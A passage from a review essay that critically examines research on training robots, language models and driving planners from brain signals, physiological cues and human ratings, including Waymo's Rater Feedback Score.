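A robot can still learn from such a decoder. If it gets a reward of 1 for no alarm and 0 for an alarm, the average reward is 0.91 for correct actions and 0.09 for errors, a difference that is easy to detect over many attempts. False alarms are a bigger problem for a robot that stops or reverses at every alarm, since almost half of those interruptions would be unnecessary. A robot that learns from the alarms would also learn to avoid quick but safe handovers if they often startled people.

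Xu and colleagues reduce the influence of the brain signal as training goes on. They multiply the reward learned from EEG by

3 × exp(−e / 80)

where e is the number of completed training episodes. The multiplier starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and is only 0.15 after 240. By the time most alarms would be false, the robot is learning almost entirely from the task reward.

### Other experiments with live EEG

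The 2017 robot arm had to match three gestures to three movements. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe several live experiments in which the robot had to learn a sequence of moves.

In one experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, 12 people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot try to reach a target. Each device started with a random policy, and after every move a decoder turned the person's brain signals into a reward of +1 or −1. The decoder was right about 73.5% of the time, yet the devices reached around 12 targets per run, compared with about two for random movement. This is better evidence than the gesture experiment that a device can learn a policy from scratch from brain signals, although the devices had only two or four possible moves and a few positions.

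Akinola and colleagues had seven people watch a simulated robot find its way around obstacles, and used a decoder to label each of the robot's actions from the viewers' brain signals. They then trained a model to predict these labels, much as an ordinary reward model predicts ratings, and used it to guide the robot's early exploration. After that, the robot continued learning from the task reward alone. It did about as well as a robot with a detailed hand-written reward. However, the results cover only the five people whose brain signals the decoder could read well enough.

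Luo and colleagues tried a similar approach on four simulated bodies used as standard tests in robotics, including an ant and a cheetah. Their decoder detected errors with 70% accuracy, and the policies trained with it did worse than policies trained on ordinary human or computer-generated comparisons. A decoder that works for a cursor on a small grid may not be accurate enough for a body with many joints.

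Asking for feedback on every move also takes a lot of a person's time, even if they only have to watch. Xu and colleagues therefore showed people a limited set of game attempts before training began and fitted a reward function to their decoded brain responses. They report that this made training 2.25 times as fast and cut the number of responses needed by 76%.

### A simulated arm and borrowed recordings

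Kim, Shin and Jang wanted to know whether ErrPs could help with a harder task. They simulated an arm with seven joints that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. The task reward covered only success and collisions. They trained the arm for 250,000 steps with different values of α:

| α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
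| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The paper concludes that a moderate amount of brain feedback speeds up learning and that too much makes the arm overcautious. The averages fit this conclusion, but the spreads are larger than most of the averages, and the paper reports no statistical test of the differences. It also says that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and barely fell at 0.3.

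A more serious problem is that the brain responses came from people who never saw this arm carry an object past obstacles. The EEG came from an existing public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng recorded from 12 people. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe what appears to be the same dataset. Participants pressed a key to indicate a direction, and the EEG recorded their reactions as a real robot turned its head either that way or another way.

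The paper says that the researchers fed these recordings to the decoder one after another during training, but it gives no rule for pairing a response to an error with a bad movement by the simulated arm. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), an earlier study with the same dataset and a similar task, also reports replaying the EEG but gives no pairing rule.

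If the brain responses were not paired with the movements, a good movement and a bad one would have had the same chance of a favourable response. The formula would then have added random noise and perhaps a small constant bonus, and the arm could not have learned from either which movements people disliked. Noise can sometimes help a robot by making it explore more, so a higher success rate would not prove that the brain signals were informative.

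The researchers might instead have used their own rule to identify bad simulated movements, then played back a brain recording from someone who had seen an error. That would fairly test whether the algorithm can cope with an unreliable decoder, but the judgment of which movements were bad would have come from the rule rather than from anyone's brain.

The earlier study's results do not settle whether the content of the brain signal matters. After training, the arm never succeeded with the task reward alone, but it succeeded 39% of the time with the EEG reward and 54% of the time with a detailed hand-written reward. It improved even with decoders that were barely better than chance. Kim, Shin and Lee take this as a sign that the method is robust, but we would expect the same result if the signal's content hardly mattered. The heaviest weight tried in the earlier study, 0.7, worked best there,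 whereas in the later study even 0.5 was harmful.

A simple control would be to train the arm again with shuffled recordings, or with the decoder's output replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. If the arm did just as well, the brain signals would not explain the improvement.

### Blood oxygen and a simulated robot

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) also used old recordings, but these included the matching robot actions. The recordings came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. fNIRS responds more slowly than EEG but locates brain activity more precisely.

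The recordings came from 21 people who had watched a simulated robot pick up and place a cube, steered it themselves, or done both. For each moment, the dataset stores what the robot did alongside the person's brain signal. The researchers fed these records to a new simulated robot as it learned, so each brain signal stayed paired with the action the person had seen or chosen.

They then tried using the decoder's output in different parts of the learning algorithm:

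- Adding it to the reward made little or no difference.
- Using it to decide which experiences the robot should replay most often helped a little.
- Using it to adjust the Q-values, the robot's estimates of each action's total reward, helped the most.

Santaniello and colleagues suggest that changing the Q-values works best because it influences the policy most directly. Their result raises doubts about the ErrP formula, which uses the brain signal where it helped least in this study. But fNIRS and EEG are different signals, and each of the study's curves averages only five training runs.

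The researchers also deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, a check that the two simulated-arm studies lacked. The benefit shrank as the corruption increased, which suggests that the robot was learning something from the decoder's output and not just benefiting from a change in the algorithm. Adding the recordings helped only early on, until the robot was succeeding in about 20% of its attempts.

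The decoder, though, learned to predict how close each action came to the choice of an already well-trained robot, not what the participants thought of the action. The researchers assumed that people would judge the actions in the same way. They already had these labels before decoding any brain signals, so the experiment shows that a robot can use a noisy, decoded version of them. The decoder might also need calibrating for each new user, since an earlier paper on this kind of data, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), found that decoders did not transfer easily from one person to another.

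### Language models and image generators

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tested whether people could train a language model just by reading. They used existing EEG from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and trained a decoder to give the positive sentence the higher score. They then used the decoder's choices as preference data to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, with DPO.

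The trained model wrote more positive reviews than the original, and did about as well as a model trained on people's explicit ratings. But the decoder had access to the words as well as the EEG, and the words did most of the work:

| Decoder's input | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The EEG added 3.6 percentage points. The drop with random noise suggests this gain did not come merely from giving the decoder more numbers. Even so, a model trained on the text-only decoder's choices performed about as well as the one trained with EEG, so the experiment does not show that the brain signals improved the final model.

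Harada and Oseki counted the positive sentence as the preferred one in every pair, whatever the readers themselves preferred, but someone can enjoy a witty, scathing review more than a bland, friendly one. The trained model sometimes turned the beginning of a negative review into praise, which was the goal of this experiment but would be a fault in most chatbots.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues used live EEG to decide when an AI-generated image should be redone. Ten healthy people looked at images and marked each one as satisfactory or not, and the best decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 81% accuracy. In the second part of the study, whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator produced a new image. The models' parameters never changed, so the next user would not benefit from earlier users' feedback.

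This loop raised the share of satisfactory images from 65% to 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model. These figures compare the first image with the result of several attempts. Rewriting the prompt might have improved the images without any EEG, and the study has no comparison group that received the same number of random revisions. The images improved steadily over five rounds, but we would also expect this from a language model that is good at spotting its own mistakes.

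The decoder learned from data recorded between 2.3 and 0.3 seconds before each participant pressed a button. This also limits its use for the people it is meant to help, because anyone who cannot press a button would need another way to mark the moment of judgement. The study could not test an alternative because its participants were healthy.

### Faces, pulse and skin

A camera is much easier to set up than an EEG cap. Santaniello and colleagues describe DQN-TAMER, a system by Arakawa and colleagues that classifies a person's emotional state, for example as happy or sad, and turns it into a positive or negative reward. They also describe EMPATHIC, by Cui and colleagues, which converts facial expressions and gestures into estimates about the task, then uses those estimates to update a policy in real time.

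The extra step could help the cup robot. Someone may smile because the handover went well, or because the robot's clumsiness is funny. If the system rewards every smile, it could learn to be clumsy. If it first estimates whether the last movement brought the cup closer to the person's hand, it can learn to interpret a smile after a near miss differently from one after a success.

Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, also fit Poole and Lee's definition of intrinsic feedback, although their review focuses on the brain. In principle, researchers could use the same method as for an ErrP by recording people's pulse during good and bad handovers, training a decoder to output p, and adding α(0.5 − p) to the task reward.

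Timing would be harder, because these signals change over seconds, while an ErrP appears within half a second. Santaniello and colleagues faced a similar delay with blood oxygen and used four-second windows. In four seconds, a robot might reach out, slow down, let go of the cup and pull back. If the person's pulse then rose, the algorithm could give the whole handover a lower score, but it would need many more handovers to learn which movement had alarmed them.

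## Do brain signals show what a person thinks of the system's action?

Two people may agree about a robot's action even when a decoder finds signs of a perceived error in only one person's brain signals. Suppose they both watch a robot thrust a cup at someone. Their brains may respond to the same mistake with differently shaped signals, only one of which the decoder detects. The decoder may also have misclassified one person's signals, as it often does for a single action. They disagree about the robot only if one of them minds the thrust and the other doesn't.

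Decoding errors can make people seem to disagree when they don't. In Iturrate and colleagues' live experiments, described in the previous section, the decoder was correct about 73.5% of the time. If two viewers agree about every action and the decoder errs independently for each viewer, their decoded labels match on 0.735² + 0.265², or 61%, of the actions. If half the system's actions are errors, that gives a kappa of only 0.22. If the viewers instead disagree about every action, their labels still match 39% of the time.

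Brain signals differ between people. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe attempts to train a decoder on some people's error-related potentials (ErrPs) and use it on others, including people with spinal cord injuries. The decoders worked acceptably, but their performance dropped after the transfer. The tasks usually had an obvious right answer, so this drop is not evidence that people have different opinions.

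### Twenty-five people and three tasks

The fNIRS study *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* measured this drop in detail. Researchers recorded blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 25 people aged 19 to 27 during three tasks. A simulated robot placed a cube on a target, a spacecraft landed between flags, and a cartoon bird flew through gaps between pipes. People watched software do each task in some sessions and controlled it themselves in others, which made six conditions with at least ten people in each.

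The decoder had to tell good performance from poor performance, or sort it into good, poor and worst. The study scores it by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of poor moments that the decoder catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a decoder raises 110 alarms and catches 70 of 100 poor moments, precision is 64%, recall is 70% and F1 is 0.67. With three classes, researchers usually calculate F1 for each class and average them.

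The paper reports that decoders trained and tested on the same group of people reached an average F1 of 67% for two classes and 46% for three. The results for new people, given later in the paper, are much worse. The group rows below are averages over the six conditions, so the second row differs slightly from the paper's own averages.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
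|---|---|---|---|
| One person | The same person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group | The same group | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| A group | A new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| A group, plus a fifth of the new person's data | The new person | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Chance | | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoder did no better than guessing on a new person. Calibrating it with some of that person's data raised F1 by about 6 points for two classes and 12 points for three. The gains of 17% and 41% given in the paper are relative increases. Even after calibration, the two-class decoder was only slightly above chance.

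Even the good scores for familiar people may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, each starting 1 or 2 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows shared most of their signal. The paper does not report that they kept neighbouring windows together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If neighbours were split between the sets, the decoder could have done well by recognising stretches of recording it had mostly seen in training. Testing it on whole attempts left out of training would rule this out.

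The results also seem to depend on the method of analysis. An earlier paper, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), appears to use the same recordings and reported 77% for two classes and 72% for three with one type of decoder.

### A label that leaves out the participant's opinion

A bigger problem is that nobody asked the participants whether each action was good. In the sessions where people watched, the software started with a near-optimal policy and later switched to a worse one. The researchers labelled everything from the switch to the end of the attempt as poor or worst. They also gave each action an error score, its average distance from the actions ten near-optimal policies would have chosen.

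If a participant disagrees with this standard, a correct reading of their opinion counts as a decoding error. Suppose the wheelchair user from the handover example watches a robot whose ten reference policies all move slowly. They approve of a brisk motion and the decoder detects their approval, but the motion is labeled "poor". If they disagreed with the standard on a fifth of the actions, a decoder that always identified their opinion correctly would score only 80%. Training on these labels would teach the decoder to predict the standard instead of the person's opinion.

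The researchers used ten policies because a task can have several good solutions, but averaging the robot's distances from them can give a good action and a bad one the same error. Suppose five policies steer left around an obstacle (−1) and five steer right (+1). A robot that goes left is 0 away from five policies and 2 away from the other five, so its average error is 1. A robot that drives straight at the obstacle (0) is 1 away from all ten, so its average error is also 1.

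The decoder could also have learned to detect something other than a judgement of the action, such as effort or confusion, and still matched the labels fairly well. Poor performance looked different on the screen, since the robot sometimes jerked or threw the cube. People who controlled the agent themselves also reported more mental effort than those who watched.

### Labels in ErrP experiments

Most of the ErrP experiments have a similar design. In Kim and colleagues' 2017 gesture study, the participants whose EEG trained the decoder saw an instruction such as "move the robot to the right", followed by a pre-recorded movement that was wrong 11% of the time. In the 13 papers reviewed in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), the robot's mistakes were usually programmed, typically in 20–35% of trials.

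The dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng, which both simulated-arm studies in the previous section used, comes a little closer to the participant's own view. According to *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, participants' key presses were guesses about a robot that moved at random, so an "error" meant that the robot's movement didn't match the person's guess. But someone can guess wrong without disliking what the robot did.

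These labels are reasonable when the mistake is obvious. If the instruction is "right" and the arm goes left, nearly everyone who is paying attention will call it an error. The labels are harder to justify when researchers apply the method to matters of taste, such as how close an arm should come to a person's face.

*Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023) used people's own judgements as labels. Seventeen people each watched a real robot arm move around a wine glass about 400 times. They held a joystick and let go when a movement seemed to risk hitting the glass, on average in 27% of movements. The recordings came from an earlier study, *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, which aimed to detect unmet personal preferences, whereas previous work had used explicit criteria for errors.

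Everyone tended to reject short paths close to the glass and accept long, wide ones, but people drew the line in different places. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's decisions, using only the length of the path and its distance from the glass. They fitted a second model to the decisions that a decoder inferred from the person's EEG. Each model then had to predict joystick releases:

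| Model fitted to | Same person's releases | Other people's releases |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick releases | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Decoded EEG | 89.9% | 88.1% |

The EEG contained some information about individual taste, but the advantage for the same person was only 1.8 percentage points. The decoder mostly recovered a standard the group shared. A model that accepted every movement would be right about 73% of the time.

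Letting go of a joystick also produces brain activity of its own, which a decoder might detect. This is less of a worry because the earlier study tested seven more people with and without the joystick and found similar error signals.

In *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots* (Fiederer, Völker and colleagues, 2019), three people used a thumbstick to continuously rate a robot arm from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) as it mimicked fetching a cup. When the hand was in the correct position to grasp the cup, a person who had never worked with robots rated it 0.00 on average, while one with years of experience rated it 0.84. Three people are too few to show that experience caused the difference, but labels based on the correct position would have hidden it.

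The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from different signals. The position of the robot's hand predicted them better than EEG, heart activity or breathing did. A study that decodes judgements from brain signals should therefore report how well the robot's movements alone predict those judgements. If adding brain signals doesn't improve the prediction, the developer could do without the EEG cap.

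### Surprise, attention and visibility

An ErrP is a response to something unexpected, and what people expect changes during training. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment in which a cursor went the wrong way in either 20% or 40% of its moves. The peaks in the brain signal were less prominent at 40%. A robot that often comes too close might therefore evoke a weaker response each time, even if the person dislikes it just as much. The decoder might also classify an unexpectedly good movement as an error.

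The signal also contains little information about how bad a mistake was. In one experiment, four people watched a robot arm reach for coloured areas that stood for a correct move, a small error or a large one. The decoder distinguished errors from correct moves with 80% accuracy, but could not distinguish small errors from large ones. An earlier study with two people had some success at this, with accuracies of roughly 60% and 70%. So far, brain signals do not reliably measure strength of preference, which ordinary comparisons also fail to record.

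The strength of the brain's error signal also depends on attention. In one of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, people moved a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and the arm unexpectedly stopped in a third of the trials. Harder arithmetic weakened the error signal. In another study, some people grew bored while guiding a robot through a large virtual maze, and their signals weakened in the second half.

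Treating the absence of an error signal as approval is dangerous because the person may not be paying attention. Someone looking out of the window will produce few error signals, so a robot that earns a reward of 1 for each action without one will receive nearly the maximum reward. Unlike a skipped rating question, this inattention leaves no gap in the data.

The brain's response can also depend on the kind of partner. *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* reports that brain activity 200 to 300 milliseconds after a disturbed action depended on whether the person was working with a human or a robot. *Human in the collaborative loop* describes experiments in which EEG signals also differed depending on whether the robot looked human. A decoder trained with one robot may therefore need recalibrating for another, even if the person's standards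 have not changed.

People must also be able to see a mistake before their brain can respond to it. Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating robotic actions*, showed 16 people with no surgical experience 1,000 short clips of a robot practising on a model torso. The robot had to press a rod against a marked organ, hard enough and in the right place to turn off the lights on it. The participants silently judged each action as good or bad. In 35% of the clips the robot failed, and some or all of the lights stayed on.

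The best decoder reached an AUC of about 67%, which means it would give a randomly chosen failed action a higher error score than a randomly chosen successful one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the lights made the two kinds of clip look different, so the decoder may partly have detected a response to a light that stayed on. Lingelbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that the largest difference in the signals came more than a second into the clip, which suggests evaluation rather than early visual processing. Researchers could separate the two by showing the same movements with the lights disconnected.

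Without the lights, however, these participants might not have noticed that the robot had pressed too gently. A surgeon might notice, and so form a judgement for the decoder to detect. The familiar early error signals did not appear in this study. Lingelbach and colleagues suggest that this was because the task was demanding and the robot's failures mattered little personally to people watching a video.

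### What wrong feedback teaches a robot

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, studied what happens when a robot learns from misread signals. Eight people directed a robot arm with gestures, as in the 2017 study, but added a new gesture partway through. The robot received a reward of 1 when the decoder found no error signal and −0.25 when it found one. In some runs the robot started with a few correct examples of the first three gestures (a "warm start"), and in others it started with none (a "cold start").

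| | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong movements | 12.6% | 31.8% |
| Wrong movements that the decoder missed | 28.8% | 37.3% |
| Correct movements that set off a false alarm | 10.5% | 13.6% |

Missed errors are a problem at the start of learning because they can give a wrong movement a positive average reward. With these rewards, that happens whenever the decoder misses more than 20% of errors. In the cold-start condition, the decoder caught 63% of wrong movements, which earned −0.25 points each, and missed 37%, which earned 1 point each. A wrong movement therefore earned about 0.21 points on average, while a correct one earned about 0.83. The robot could learn the difference once it had tried both, but until then the rewards encouraged it to repeat the wrong movement. One person's decoder missed so many errors that the robot failed to learn from a cold start.

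Kim and colleagues conclude that missed errors do more harm than false alarms. In cold-start runs, the number of missed errors had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of wrong movements, while false alarms had no clear correlation. But a robot that makes more mistakes also gives the decoder more chances to miss one, so part of that correlation would appear even if missed errors did no harm. The rates in the table avoid much of this problem. In cold-start runs, the correlation with wrong movements was 0.71 for the rate of missed errors and 0.49 for the rate of false alarms. In warm-start runs, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.58 respectively. Both kinds of error therefore seem to matter, and false alarms may matter more once the robot has some knowledge. The comparison between starts is uncertain because everyone did the warm-start runs first and may have been tired by the time they did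 the cold-start runs.

The robot can learn the wrong thing even when the decoder correctly detects the person's response, because the sensor can misread the person's gesture. This happened with nearly 6% of gestures. If someone signalled "left" and the sensor recorded "right", the robot might move right. The decoder would detect that the person saw a mistake, but the robot would learn that moving right was the wrong response to the "right" gesture. In one run with nine misread gestures, this produced wrong feedback six times. Twice, the decoder missed the person's response, so the sensor's and decoder's errors cancelled out.

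Random decoding errors mainly slow learning. In simulations that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, a robot needed 3 to 5 steps to reach its target with a perfect decoder, 7 with one that was 80% accurate, and 15 with one that was 60% accurate. More feedback can make up for such errors, but not for a decoder that consistently reflects the researchers' standard instead of the person's.

### Combining several people's signals

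If one person's signals are unreliable, a developer could try combining those of several viewers. Researchers often pool recordings from many people to train a decoder, as in the fNIRS study, but this does not combine their judgements. As Achanccaray and colleagues describe them, none of the 13 papers in their review merges several people's responses to the same action into one reward.

Sivakumar and Fekri's poster for their project *Multi-Human Assisted Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes using the decoder's confidence and reducing the influence of labels that are probably wrong. It does not give a rule for combining feedback from different people or for handling disagreement between them.

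A majority vote of decoded labels would work well if all the viewers agreed. With five viewers and independent decoders that are each right 73.5% of the time, the majority would be right 88% of the time. But if three viewers saw a mistake and two did not, the decoded majority would match the viewers' actual majority only about 61% of the time. Even if all five agreed, their decoded labels would split 3–2 in 38% of cases, so a developer could not tell from one viewing whether the viewers disagreed.

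Showing everyone the same clip several times would reduce the random error, but a mistake is less surprising when people have seen it before, so repetition could also weaken the signal. A better test might use different clips that show the same kind of movement and ask people for their opinion of each. Researchers could then check whether the decoder detects real disagreements, not just the mistakes that everyone notices.

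### Are involuntary signals more honest?

People can choose a rating to please an employer, or click at random to finish sooner. An ErrP arises without any decision to give feedback, so it is harder to fake than a rating. The fNIRS study also argues that explicit feedback can be shallow and may miss how people assess an action internally. Brain signals could reveal a reaction that someone withholds out of politeness.

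A person's honest first reaction may differ from their considered judgement. Someone may flinch at a robot's fast handover and then decide that it was exactly what they needed. On a rating form, they can think for a moment and give the handover a high score. A decoder that reads the first second of EEG records the flinch, and the person may never know that it counted against the robot.

The decoder also cannot identify the reason for a reaction. The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot replies could give their reasons in interviews. One expected a disclaimer and another did not. An error signal does not show whether the person objected to the speed, the distance or the angle of the cup. If the system draws the wrong conclusion, the person needs some other way to correct it.

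How faithfully brain signals reflect a person's opinion also depends on how researchers trained the decoder. In the wine-glass experiment, the decoder learned from people's deliberate decisions to let go of the joystick, and those decisions predicted their preferences better than the EEG did. When people can answer, asking them is simpler and, on this evidence, slightly more accurate. The case for brain signals is stronger for people whose disabilities prevent them from answering.

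Raters also have less control over brain signals than over explicit ratings, because they can decline to compare two clips but can't choose whether to produce an ErrP. The recording may reveal more than their opinion of the robot, since researchers use fNIRS to track attention and mental workload. A worker who agrees to judge a robot has not necessarily agreed to let an employer monitor their attention.

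In one system in Achanccaray and colleagues' review, a person supervised a robot that chose where to drill. When the decoder detected an error in the robot's choice, the supervisor could redirect the robot with a hand gesture, which sensors read from their muscles. The robot ended up with the correct target 97.3% of the time, even though ErrP detection was only about 54% accurate in a test with two people, so the high success rate was presumably due mostly to the gestures. A developer could similarly use brain signals during training to pick out moments that may have bothered someone, then ask the person about them and use the answer as the reward.

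## How are human ratings used to judge and train self-driving cars?

A person who rates a self-driving car's plan can name the fault, such as braking too late, which a brain signal does not show. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a dataset built on such ratings. It contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Software searched Waymo's driving logs for these situations, and people then reviewed the results. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software picked out 6,888 miles and the reviewers kept about 30% of what it found.

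### From a scene to three rated paths

Waymo has published ratings for 479 of the recordings. It keeps the ratings for another 1,505 hidden so that it can test other teams' software on them. The rating works like this:

1. A rater watches the recording and picks the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond, for example by braking.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds. Software narrows these down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
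3. The rater chooses three of them. At least one must be a good response, and the others should show different behaviour that may be worse.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. If a path has several faults at once, the rater may deduct more.

Under these rules, a path whose only fault is a safety fault scores 8 points, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. A path that is both unsafe and illegal can score 6, the minimum that Xu, Lin and colleagues require for a "safe and feasible" path. A rater can use the extra deductions to avoid such results, but the total alone does not show which faults the path had.

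Raters can also replay what other road users did next, which the car could not know. If a pedestrian seemed about to step off the kerb but didn't, raters might deduct a point from a path for unnecessary braking, even though slowing down was sensible at the time. The replay is also limited because the other road users respond to what the recorded car did, not to the path under review.

### The Rater Feedback Score

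Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares a new plan with the three rated paths at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. At each moment, the plan earns this from each path:

points = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the rater's score for the path, and m measures how far the plan is from that path. To find m, the software divides the lengthwise distance by a lengthwise margin and the sideways distance by a sideways margin, then takes the larger result. A plan within both margins (m ≤ 1) receives the full s points. Above that, each increase of 1 in m divides the points by ten.

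At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, the margins are 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at five seconds. They shrink at lower speeds and are half as large below 1.4 metres per second.

Suppose that, at three seconds, a plan is 1.5 m to the side of a path rated 10. Then m is 1.5, and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2 points. The plan is also within the margins of a path rated 7, so it gets 7, the higher of the two scores. If it is still 1.5 m from the better path at five seconds, it is within the wider margin and scores 10. The final score is the average of the scores at the two times, 8.5. The software raises any final score below 4 to 4.

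This method accepts several good answers in one scene. If a rater gives 10 both to waiting behind a stopped bus and to passing it carefully, a plan can earn full marks by doing either. However, the score uses a single number for each path, so it doesn't show disagreement if one rater gives the passing manoeuvre 10 and another gives it 6. Xu, Lin and colleagues do not report how many raters scored each path or how often they agreed, so readers cannot calculate kappa or alpha from the published scores.

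Counting only the highest score can also make a plan's score too high. Suppose a small object lies in the road, and the rater gives 10 to a path that passes it on the left, 10 to one that passes it on the right, and 2 to one that hits it. At three seconds, the good paths are 2.5 m apart and the bad one is midway between them. A plan that copies the bad path exactly is 1.25 m from each good one, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6 points, instead of 2. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences, since a plan gets 4 whether it copies a path rated 1 or is far from all three.

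To check the score, Waymo's researchers changed a simple driving model in ways they expected to improve it, such as adding more cameras. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This matched their expectations, but they did not ask new raters whether the higher-scoring plans were better.

### Using the score as a reward

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the Rater Feedback Score both to train and to test a vision-language driving model, also called Poutine. The model takes in images and text and writes its planned path as text. It first learned to imitate recorded driving from Japan and from Waymo's dataset. Then, for each of the 479 scenes with public ratings, it generated eight plans at a time, and training favoured those with higher scores.

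On Waymo's hidden test, this last stage raised the score from 7.91 to 7.99, enough to top the 2025 leaderboard. Nearly all of Poutine's ability came from imitation. On the public scenes, the underlying model scored 5.59 before training on any driving data and 8.12 after learning from recordings.

The path that the recorded car took scores 8.13 on those scenes. Waymo collected the recordings from a mixture of human drivers and its own software, so this score is not quite a measure of human driving. By October 2026, the best published result on the hidden test was 8.135. Seo and Joa achieved it with a small controller trained on 120 of the rated scenes (*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, 2026). The two scores come from different scenes, so they do not show that software now drives better than the recorded cars.

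Xu, Lin and colleagues argue that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning than a rival model, AutoVLA, because AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. That may be right, but the two models also differed in their training data, and we would expect a model trained on a score to improve on that score.

A model can also exploit the score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a plan can drift between the two moments at which it is scored, and that a model can overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. Its modified reward checks the plan at every second from one to five. It also replaces the highest score with an average over the rated paths that gives better paths more weight.

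However, averaging brings back an old problem. In the example of the object in the road, the two good paths would have equal weight and the bad one almost none. A plan that passed on the left would earn about 5.2 points at three seconds, because it is far from the good path on the right. A plan that drove into the object would earn 5.6, because it is fairly close to both good paths. Waymo's original rule handles this case better, giving the first plan 10 and the second 5.6.

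### Do high scores mean safe plans?

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators whether a self-driving car's plan added a danger in 151 of Waymo's public scenes. Annotators saw the plan next to the path the recorded car took and could answer yes, no or not sure. AI agents and human reviewers then checked which dangers were present.

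Plans from the team's own reconstruction of Poutine added at least one danger in 65% of scenes, and plans from another leading model, RAP, did so in 51%. When the researchers sorted plans into ten groups by Rater Feedback Score, 40% of those in the highest-scoring group still added a danger. That group is small, since 151 scenes split into ten groups average about 15 each. Annotators also had to flag every plausible threat, including risks that might arise later, so the percentages are not collision rates. But the result fits the arithmetic above, in which a plan close to a good path earns many points even if the small difference causes a collision.

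Three of the project's researchers agreed fairly well on the labels for Poutine's plans, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 after leaving out scenes marked "unsure". Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Sun, Zheng and colleagues think the outsiders found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a line drawn on a picture. Another possibility is that the researchers had developed a shared idea of danger while designing the test.

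### Judging whether a rule applies

Other driving tests use no raters and score a plan against fixed rules, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance. These rules can penalise good driving, for example when a driver crosses the centre line to get round roadworks.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia project, presents a judge that takes into account the reasons a car might have for breaking a rule. A vision-language model selects which of seven rules are relevant to the scene, and ordinary software then measures how well the car followed them. In one clip, a car moves into the opposite lane to avoid a construction zone. Scoring with fixed rules penalises it heavily, while DriveJudge gives it full marks.

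The judge learned from human ratings of human driving. Annotators watched recordings, said whether the driving was reasonable in that context, and briefly explained why. They labelled 10,732 segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second clips; 15.3% of the clips were rated unreasonable. Because many clips came from the same segment and share its rating, the dataset contains fewer separate judgements than clips. The paper does not report how often annotators agreed.

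On 1,083 test clips, the larger of two versions of DriveJudge reached an AUC of 79% and the fixed rules reached 58%. Chance would give 50%. When a score above 0.9 counted as "reasonable", DriveJudge matched the human verdict on 84% of clips and the fixed rules on 44%. With a cut-off of 0.7, the figures were 81% and 67%. A judge that called every clip reasonable would have been right 77% of the time, so AUC is the fairer comparison.

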